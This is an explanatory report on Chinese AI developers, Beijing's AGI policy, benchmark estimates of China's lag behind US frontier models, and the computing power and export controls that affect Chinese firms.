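# Chinese AGI development: how Chinese developers compare with the United States and its allies, and what Chinese law and regulation do to their progress

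## Who builds advanced AI in China, and is AGI their aim?

China has the largest group of advanced AI developers outside the United States. They include internet companies with hundreds of millions of users, start-ups a few years old, laboratories funded by central and local governments, and Huawei, which designs chips as well as models. The US government restricts the advanced chips and chipmaking tools they can buy. The Chinese government controls what their models may generate for the public, and in 2026 it began to tighten control over which parts of the technology may leave the country. Observers disagree about how much each government's restrictions slow Chinese developers, and about what the developers and the Chinese leadership are trying to build.

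Much of that second disagreement concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, broadly understood as AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. There is no agreed definition more precise than that. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the American goal as a system that can match or exceed human performance "across most cognitive tasks". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese laboratories at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 used a plainer test, AI "smart enough to do human work", and treated it as one long-term goal among several. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI", so a good part of the argument over Beijing's intentions depends on how one translates it.

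A modern AI model consists largely of parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. To train a model, the developer feeds it vast amounts of text, code and images, compares its predictions with the real data, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Answering one question with the finished model takes far less computing power than training it, but serving millions of people takes a great deal. Compute is the computing power used for training or running a model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the "weights") the developer has published, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. A closed model's parameters stay on the developer's servers, and customers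 reach it through an app, a website or an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send it requests.

### The developers

Four large platform companies build models alongside much bigger existing businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company claims higher coding scores than Claude Fable 5.1, a recent model from the US developer Anthropic, and promises smaller versions soon (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released its Seed 2.1 series in June (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*) and is reportedly considering a far larger model (TechNode, 2026, *ByteDance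 reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans*). Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, launched Hunyuan 4 in the autumn (Сизов, 2026, *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*). Baidu, the search company, released Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview on 12 November, according to the state-run Global Times (2026, *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*).

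DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up best known abroad, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model of January 2025 persuaded many people in China and the United States that China had nearly caught up, and its recent V4.1-Flash led global weekly usage rankings in late October 2026. Moonshot's current model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in November. It uses the same base model as its predecessor, and most of the improvement came from further training. MiniMax has long specialised in multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text. The term "start-up" fits this group less well now that Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public and DeepSeek, according to Graylin and colleagues, is partly state-owned.

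Huawei differs from the other developers because it also supplies them with chips. It trains its own Pangu models, but its Ascend AI chips matter more to the rest of the industry. Zhipu, for example, has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on them. In July 2026 Huawei exhibited the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 Ascend chips so that they work more like a single computer.

The state-backed laboratories are smaller model makers, but they matter more as places where officials and scientists meet. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the open-weight InternLM models and runs OpenCompass, a testing system covering hundreds of benchmarks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence works on "world models", which simulate how an environment responds to an action. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose name includes the disputed term, was founded in 2020 under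 the computer-vision researcher Zhu Song-Chun, with backing from the city government and two national ministries.

### Which part of the state does what

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national AI plans, and the Communist Party's Politburo sets the direction they follow. Three bodies carry out most industrial policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handles economic planning, the Ministry of Science and Technology funds and coordinates research, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the use of AI in factories and telecoms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates content, including what public AI services may generate, and developers must go through it before launching such a service. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, and the Ministry of Public Security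 runs the police. The Ministry of Commerce controls technology exports, which mattered little to AI developers until 2026.

These agencies have overlapping responsibilities and compete with each other. When the government issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, the CAC signed first, the NDRC second, and five other bodies after them. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, treats that order as a rough measure of influence, and the NDRC's second place as a sign that economic growth had become more important relative to content control.

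### What the national plans contain

In its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the State Council aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. The plan includes a line on "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", which Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites as the point where general intelligence became a research target. That reading relies on some hindsight, because Chinese leaders in 2017 thought of AI mainly as facial recognition, speech recognition and industrial automation, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian takes Chinese AGI ambitions seriously but accepts that the 2017 wording could safely be read as general-purpose AI.

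The "AI Plus" initiative followed in August 2025. United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* describes it as a directive to guide AI adoption across the economy, building on the 2017 plan. It covers science, industry, consumption, public administration and international cooperation, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told a Davos audience that the document has no "words talking about AGI" and none about chips either. Beijing clearly cares about chips, so the omission of AGI is only weak evidence that it lacks interest in AGI. The document does show that the State Council wanted local officials to work on AI adoption.

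A term that can be translated as AGI appeared in a central planning document in March 2026. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, encourages work on several kinds of AI and, in Qian's translation, calls for researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), translates the same term as "general-purpose AI". Qian's translation seems more accurate, because the plan's next sentence uses a separate phrase for general-purpose large models, which suggests the drafters meant two different things. It is less clear how much AGI mattered to them. One contributor to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, an online discussion, observed that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. The government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's tasks,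 doesn't mention AGI. The plan refers to AI in general much more often. The economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions, up from six in the 2021 plan.

### What company leaders want

Company leaders talk about AGI much less guardedly. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, and in 2025 he described three internal bets on how to get there: mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language. Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was "a certainty" and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Сизов describes AGI as Alibaba's main goal. Zhang Peng of Zhipu talks about building a "brain", giving it hands and feet, and letting it learn from the results of its actions. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly wants staff to pursue the upper limit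 of intelligence rather than a short-term lead, but this comes from a summary of unconfirmed reports in DoNews' *字节Seed*.

Some of this is salesmanship, since Zhang Peng was speaking shortly before Zhipu's share offering and Wu runs a company that rents out computing power. American executives have the same incentives. Not everyone in Chinese industry shares the sentiment, either. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, believes China should use AI on practical problems of development and leave the pursuit of AGI, with its philosophical questions about human existence, to the Americans.

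The Chinese conception of AGI also tends to differ. Leading US developers mostly expect to reach AGI by automating AI research, with models that write the code for better models. Qian finds that Chinese scientists more often treat interaction with the physical world as central. In their approach, a model perceives its surroundings, predicts what an action will do, acts through a robot or other device, and trains on the result. Each cycle takes longer than it would in software alone, but the approach suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian suspects that the theory and the chip shortage developed together.

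However, the terms Chinese developers use are a poor guide to what they are working on. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published work on a system that fed records of its own tool use back into training. By the institute's account, the system discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. People in San Francisco would describe both as steps toward self-improving AI, but the Chinese teams presented them as work on agents and on the state's targets for AI adoption.

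### Spreading AI or pursuing AGI?

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute over Beijing's aims as a dialogue between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The sceptical position has the more prominent defenders. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI". According to Chan (2026), they want a general-purpose technology that will raise output in manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call the strategy "diffusion-forward" in a working paper that Harvard D3 discusses.

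Their best evidence is where the state puts its effort. Robots and other "embodied" AI are a main target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. The crash programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is meant to build a self-sufficient chip industry. As the analyst Kendra Schaefer reads it for DigiChina, the five-year plan would pool computing power nationally and send work to underused data centres. A government that expected AGI soon, and thought the first country to reach it would win, would more likely gather its best chips in one or two laboratories.

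The fullest case for the other reading comes from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, which holds that Beijing treats breakthroughs and deployment as two halves of one project. Its case rests on a trail of official acts:

- the founding of BIGAI in 2020;
- a 2023 Beijing city policy that funds algorithm research and calls for "exploring new paths toward AGI";
- a Chinese Academy of Sciences centre for AGI software in 2024;
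- a Shanghai programme of April 2025 that divides AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence;
- a Politburo session the same month, at which President Xi Jinping urged colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

There is some evidence that Chinese officials are aiming for AGI, but it is mixed. Xi did not name AGI as the goal in the remarks Jamestown quotes, and some local funding seems to have gone to general-purpose AI for business. Anhui province, for instance, co-hosted a national "general artificial intelligence innovation application competition" in 2023, with more than 300 teams and subsidies for winners who set up locally. BIGAI and the Beijing city policy are stronger evidence, since both concern basic research into general intelligence.

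Two further facts support this side more strongly than the slogans do. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo at that April 2025 session, defines AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, so the Politburo has at least heard from someone who has thought about AGI. The state also now owns part of DeepSeek, whose founder openly seeks AGI. Graylin and colleagues report that the company has no conventional business model. Investors value it partly because they expect the state to support it.

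The sceptics' evidence also has a weakness they seldom address, which is that deployment counts against an AGI programme only if the people in charge see the two as alternatives. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the city's AGI initiatives as exposing AI to real-world problems to make it more general. Wu and Zhang Peng describe the same route. On that view, putting a robot on an assembly line serves both economic policy and AGI research, so outsiders cannot tell from the number of robots which of the two Beijing thinks it is funding.

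Large, concentrated spending on training would be stronger evidence that the government is pursuing AGI, but there is little evidence of such spending. Paul Triolo points out in the DigiChina forum that the five-year plan includes "ultra-large" computing clusters, but the plan speaks only of exploring them, the same verb it uses for AGI. Qian's description of the leadership as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits the evidence as of late 2026 better than either of the stronger claims. Several of the companies want to build AGI. The central government lets them try and owns a stake in at least one, but it has not organised its AI policy around their success.

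### Does Beijing tighten its grip when it feels strong?

How much freedom Chinese AI companies have may depend less on AGI than on how secure the country's leaders feel. In a mid-2025 paper, the Carnegie Endowment argued that Chinese AI policy moves in a cycle. Leaders loosen control and use technology to drive growth when they believe China is behind, and reassert control when they believe it is strong and the economy can bear the cost.

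The paper divides the record into four periods. From 2017 to early 2020, China felt it was catching up, investment was heavy and regulation was minimal. From 2020 to late 2022, with Chinese companies dominant in facial recognition and economic growth rebounding to 8.4 percent in 2021, the party cracked down on its technology companies, and the CAC wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The third period began in November 2022, when ChatGPT ended China's confidence in its technology just as the economy was weakening. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules in July were softer. The fourth period began with DeepSeek's R1. For the first time the two drivers diverged, as the technology looked strong while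 the economy stayed weak.

The account is useful, but three earlier periods are little evidence of a cycle, and one of them fits poorly. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth had fallen to 2.3 percent. Regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, that November, before the boom that supposedly allowed such moves.

The paper did not predict which driver would prevail after R1, but it noted early signs that control was returning. Provincial officials were reportedly screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees had reportedly handed in their passports. The months since then have tested the idea more fairly, with mixed results.

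Chinese policy has not moved back toward a crackdown. AI Plus pushes officials and companies to adopt models faster. The five-year plan endorses "trigger-based regulation". In the DigiChina forum, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains that this means letting a technology develop and stepping in once concrete harms appear. Rules for labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, but regulators had adopted them that March. However, after Washington relaxed its own ban on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect domestic chipmakers, which reduced Chinese developers' options. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* describes self-reliance as the leadership's top goal in such decisions.

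China is moving to restrict the AI technology that leaves the country. In July 2026 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, along with tougher penalties for technology theft, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Within days Xi was in Shanghai promoting Chinese open-source models to the developing world, a contrast Tan (2026) points out in *China wants the world to use its AI*. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters.

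AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover deploying restricted technology abroad but exempt access through apps, websites and APIs, and anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Less than a week later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration required to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews.

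Alibaba decided to keep Qwen4-Max closed the day after the ministry's consultation was due to end, but the timing is weak evidence that the government pushed for it. In July the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no government pressure to close their weights, and they attributed Alibaba's more closed approach to business reasons.

The Carnegie cycle is weakest at explaining the motive for the export controls. A government restricts exports only of things it thinks worth guarding, so the controls partly fit a leadership that feels strong. But officials were also reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose capacity for cyberattacks alarmed them and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. That is the worry of a country that thinks it is behind, and by the cycle's logic it should have brought looser rules. Rules at home did stay fairly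 loose, but the same worry also gave Beijing a reason to keep its best technology from leaving.

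## How far behind the US frontier are Chinese models?

Chinese leaders have good reason to think their country is behind, but on most measures the gap is now less than a year. Independent testers who compared models released in 2026 mostly found lags of four to eight months. Other estimates fall well outside that range. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up (summarised in Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). The same month, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the lag at six to 18 months and blamed a shortage of computing power (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*).

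### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and it is useful for only a few years. Early models fail almost all of it, and later the good ones get almost all of it right. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

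The method, item response theory, comes from psychological and educational testing. It gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. In the simplest version, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Epoch's version works with whole benchmarks and also estimates how sharply each one separates strong models from slightly weaker ones. A model can get a score without having taken every test.

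Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and it scores 144.0 in Epoch AI's table. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed it with 145.3 on 25 July, so by this comparison China was four months behind.

A different choice of US model would have given a different answer. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, three weeks after Gemini, and it scores 146.8. Qwen3 scored lower, as did three of the leading Chinese models of the following months: Qwen3-Max in September, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. These models were therefore still behind o3 more than seven months after its release. The margins of error are also wide, and those for Gemini and Qwen3 overlap so much that the true order of the two could be reversed.

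Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States.

That comparison uses scores up to December 2025. The closest thing to an update is Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, in which the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure is a fair proxy for China's lag because the strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. It leaves out closed Chinese models, and including them could only shorten the lag.

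However, a shorter lag doesn't have to mean a smaller gap in ability. At the end of 2025, the top model in Epoch's table, Gemini 3 Pro, was about nine points above the best Chinese models. In 2026 the open models have trailed by eight points on average, which is barely less. The lag in months fell because the US frontier was moving faster. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by 14 points per year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that pace it takes almost seven months to gain eight points, but US developers now seem to do it in about four. The calculation is rough because the two comparisons cover different groups of models, but it fits thezvi's remark in *On Kimi K3* that the months are "denser now".

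### What the US government's testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months, with V4 close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

CAISI also uses item response theory. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gave each field equal weight. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest US model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The gap implies that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving.

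The results for individual tests explain most of the disagreement with DeepSeek:

| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
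| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | Held back | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Held back | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 does well on familiar public tests and much worse on the two whose questions the testers keep private. One likely reason is that public questions, or close copies of them, end up in training data, and developers practise for the tests that customers look at. But this can't be the whole explanation, because V4 also does badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. The tests with the widest gaps are also the hardest. Every model scores 90 percent or more on the mathematics tests, so those scores show little difference between the models.

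CAISI has an interest in the results, since it belongs to the same department that writes the chip export rules, and outsiders can't rerun a secret test like PortBench. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. The eight-month figure is also close to Epoch's average.

A later Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, no better than V4 two months earlier and far below Opus 4.8's 61 percent.

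The Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual statistical report, puts the US lead at about 2.7 percentage points. This is a difference in scores, and it can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on that measure rise. The same is true of the gaps in the CAISI table, where Opus 4.6 leads V4 by one point on GPQA-Diamond and by 16 on PortBench.

Stanford takes its comparison from Arena, a site where users put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The votes are useful evidence of what people like, but weaker evidence of whether a model can work through a long task without supervision, because few voters will spend hours checking the result.

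### Kimi K3 and its successor

These ways of measuring give the most divergent results for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. It immediately took first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking, ahead of both, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that it had "all but erased" the American lead. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third, slightly behind the same two models.

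*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives two quite different lags for K3. The model was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Its preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch's scale fell between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

The second figure is the better guide to general ability. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot had concentrated on both. K3 was weaker elsewhere. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included no serious mathematics test and no cybersecurity test, and K3 still beat Fable 5 on only 12 of them. thezvi's guess of a six-month gap, with a minimum of four, is close to the Epoch-based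 figure.

In July, British and US government testers ran Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven.

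Kimi K3 did even worse at building exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the target machine. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws in the test, while the top US models averaged 20.

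These tests probably exaggerate the general gap, because US developers had just made some of their largest gains in hacking, and the testers switched off some of the safeguards on the US models to see their full ability. The results still matter because they measure performance on long tasks, where small weaknesses compound, and user votes mostly miss this. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 95 percent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, finishes the task only about one time in five.

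Moonshot closed much of that distance quickly. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so the lag on this kind of task was about four months. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has broadly held since then.

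### US models the rankings leave out

All these figures depend on which models the testers can access. According to RANE (2026), the public rankings that put K3 near the top excluded Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not released to the public. The US government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos, called Mythos Preview, by 24 February, six weeks before selected outside organisations got it. Some of China's apparent progress in July was therefore due to delays in American releases.

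K3 scored far below Mythos, so adding Mythos to the table changes how far US developers had advanced since reaching K3's level, but not when they first reached it. Extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release. The error bars on that lag are wide, at roughly nine to 14 months, and at least for hacking, Chinese models already appear to be catching up faster than projected.

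The scores may overstate Chinese developers' abilities for another reason. Moonshot and DeepSeek both trained their latest models partly on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a technique known as distillation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). Benchmarks can't distinguish ability gained this way from ability a company could have developed alone. For that reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, would rather know how large the gap would be if US developers slowed down. That is a reasonable question, especially for anyone planning such a slowdown, but what a model can do now matters more to a business choosing one or a security agency worried about hackers.

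### Are America's allies any closer?

The best-known developer in an allied country is Mistral, in France. Where the two can be compared on Epoch's scale, Mistral was further behind the US frontier than Chinese developers were. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 in May 2025, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed eight months earlier, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 had passed it by January 2025, with a score of 139.3.

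This is slightly unfair to Mistral, because R1 reasons at length before answering and Medium 3 does not. DeepSeek's V3 of March 2025, a more similar model, scored 136.5, which is within the margin of error. Mistral has since released Large 4 with open weights. It has no Epoch score, so its lag can't be calculated in the same way, and a result from May 2025 is too old to use instead. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) recommends Large 4 to companies as a second source alongside Chinese open models, which is a reason to use it even if it is weaker.

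Epoch lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models as both American and British, which complicates the comparison. If they counted as British, a US ally would have had the top model in Epoch's table at the end of 2025. But Google, an American company, owns DeepMind, and no other developer in an allied country has a comparable claim to the top position.

### Could the lag grow to nine months?

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware warned in a headline that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The same figure appears in a report by The Information, summarised by KIberblick. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if US developers managed to stop distillation completely. The nine-month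 figure is therefore a forecast by people at one Chinese company, and it depends on a condition that US developers have not yet met.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because US safeguards against distillation had improved, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 23 November, Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing, smaller model. New US limits on overseas computing could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. If Moonshot lost its overseas computing entirely, its usual six months between major releases could become a year, which would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). These accounts come from anonymous sources, some of whom may want Washington or Beijing to hear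 that the restrictions hurt.

A nine-month gap would also be less unusual than the headline implies. CAISI measured a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 in the spring, and Epoch's maximum is 14 months. But US models now improve more in nine months than they used to.

Delays alone could widen the lag, because it grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears. On AISI's hacking tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a US model from June 2026. If no Chinese developer improves on it by March 2027, the lag on those tests will be nine months, even if none of them has become less capable. That would take delays at several companies at once, because if only one is late, another, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, could release something better in the meantime.

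## How much computing power can Chinese firms reach, and what do US export controls cut off?

By the best public estimate, Chinese developers can use about one-seventh of the world's AI computing power, and more than a third of that is in data centres outside China. For four years, US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. On 19 November 2026, the US government moved to end such rentals, which is one reason Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 may be late.

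### Counting the chips

Analysts compare stocks of different AI chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the dominant US designer, launched in 2022. Analysts divide each chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, as about 0.15.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria counts the chips available to Chinese firms in early 2026, using sales data, smuggling reports and plans for data centres:

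| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and its rival AMD publish accounts. Nearly half of that capacity comes from about 1.5 million H20s, whose usefulness is understated by the unit used here. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it may be better than an H100 at running a finished model for users, though it's much worse for training one. The figure for Chinese-made chips may instead be too high, because it is unclear whether they reach their advertised speeds in practice. Huawei's chips make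 up more than three-quarters of that Chinese-made capacity.

The figure for rented capacity is the least certain. Zakaria started with known projects, the largest of which was a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for undiscovered clusters. None of the four big American cloud companies would say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese firms can use the rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between countries. This seems wrong, because the chips that constantly exchange data during a training run can all be in the same Malaysian building. The developer in Beijing only has to send the code and data and collect the finished weights. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese limits on taking user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

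Two cross-checks support the total. Nick Corvino, also at ChinaTalk, started from the computing power that Chinese AI services seem to need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two did not share their numbers until they had finished. Corvino concedes that both could still be wrong, with errors that cancel out. The same reader also cited a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the table's 1.8 million without rented capacity.

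### The American advantage

Zakaria compares the Chinese total with Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers have sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s. Subtracting the Chinese total leaves about 17 million for everyone else, mostly American companies, or six for every one that Chinese firms can use. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, uses a similar ratio of six or seven to one for 2027 if Washington does not enforce its controls strictly.

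Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described a much bigger gap at a Beijing conference in January 2026, saying that US laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones (eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026)).

These figures can both be right, because Lin was comparing laboratories, and the national totals include every company that owns an AI chip. Lin also said that OpenAI was putting huge resources into the next generation of research, while Chinese teams were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". If a Chinese laboratory has a sixth of its rival's chips and uses most of them to serve users, it can easily have a twentieth as much computing power for research. Nobody has published the breakdown of chip use needed to test this, so Lin's range is better treated as an insider's impression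 than as a measurement.

American companies also have larger individual sites, which matter for training because the chips need fast connections to each other. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026), Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

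### How many chips are smuggled?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about as much computing power as xAI, one of the leading US developers, had at the time. The estimate is higher than Zakaria's, mostly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips in 2025.

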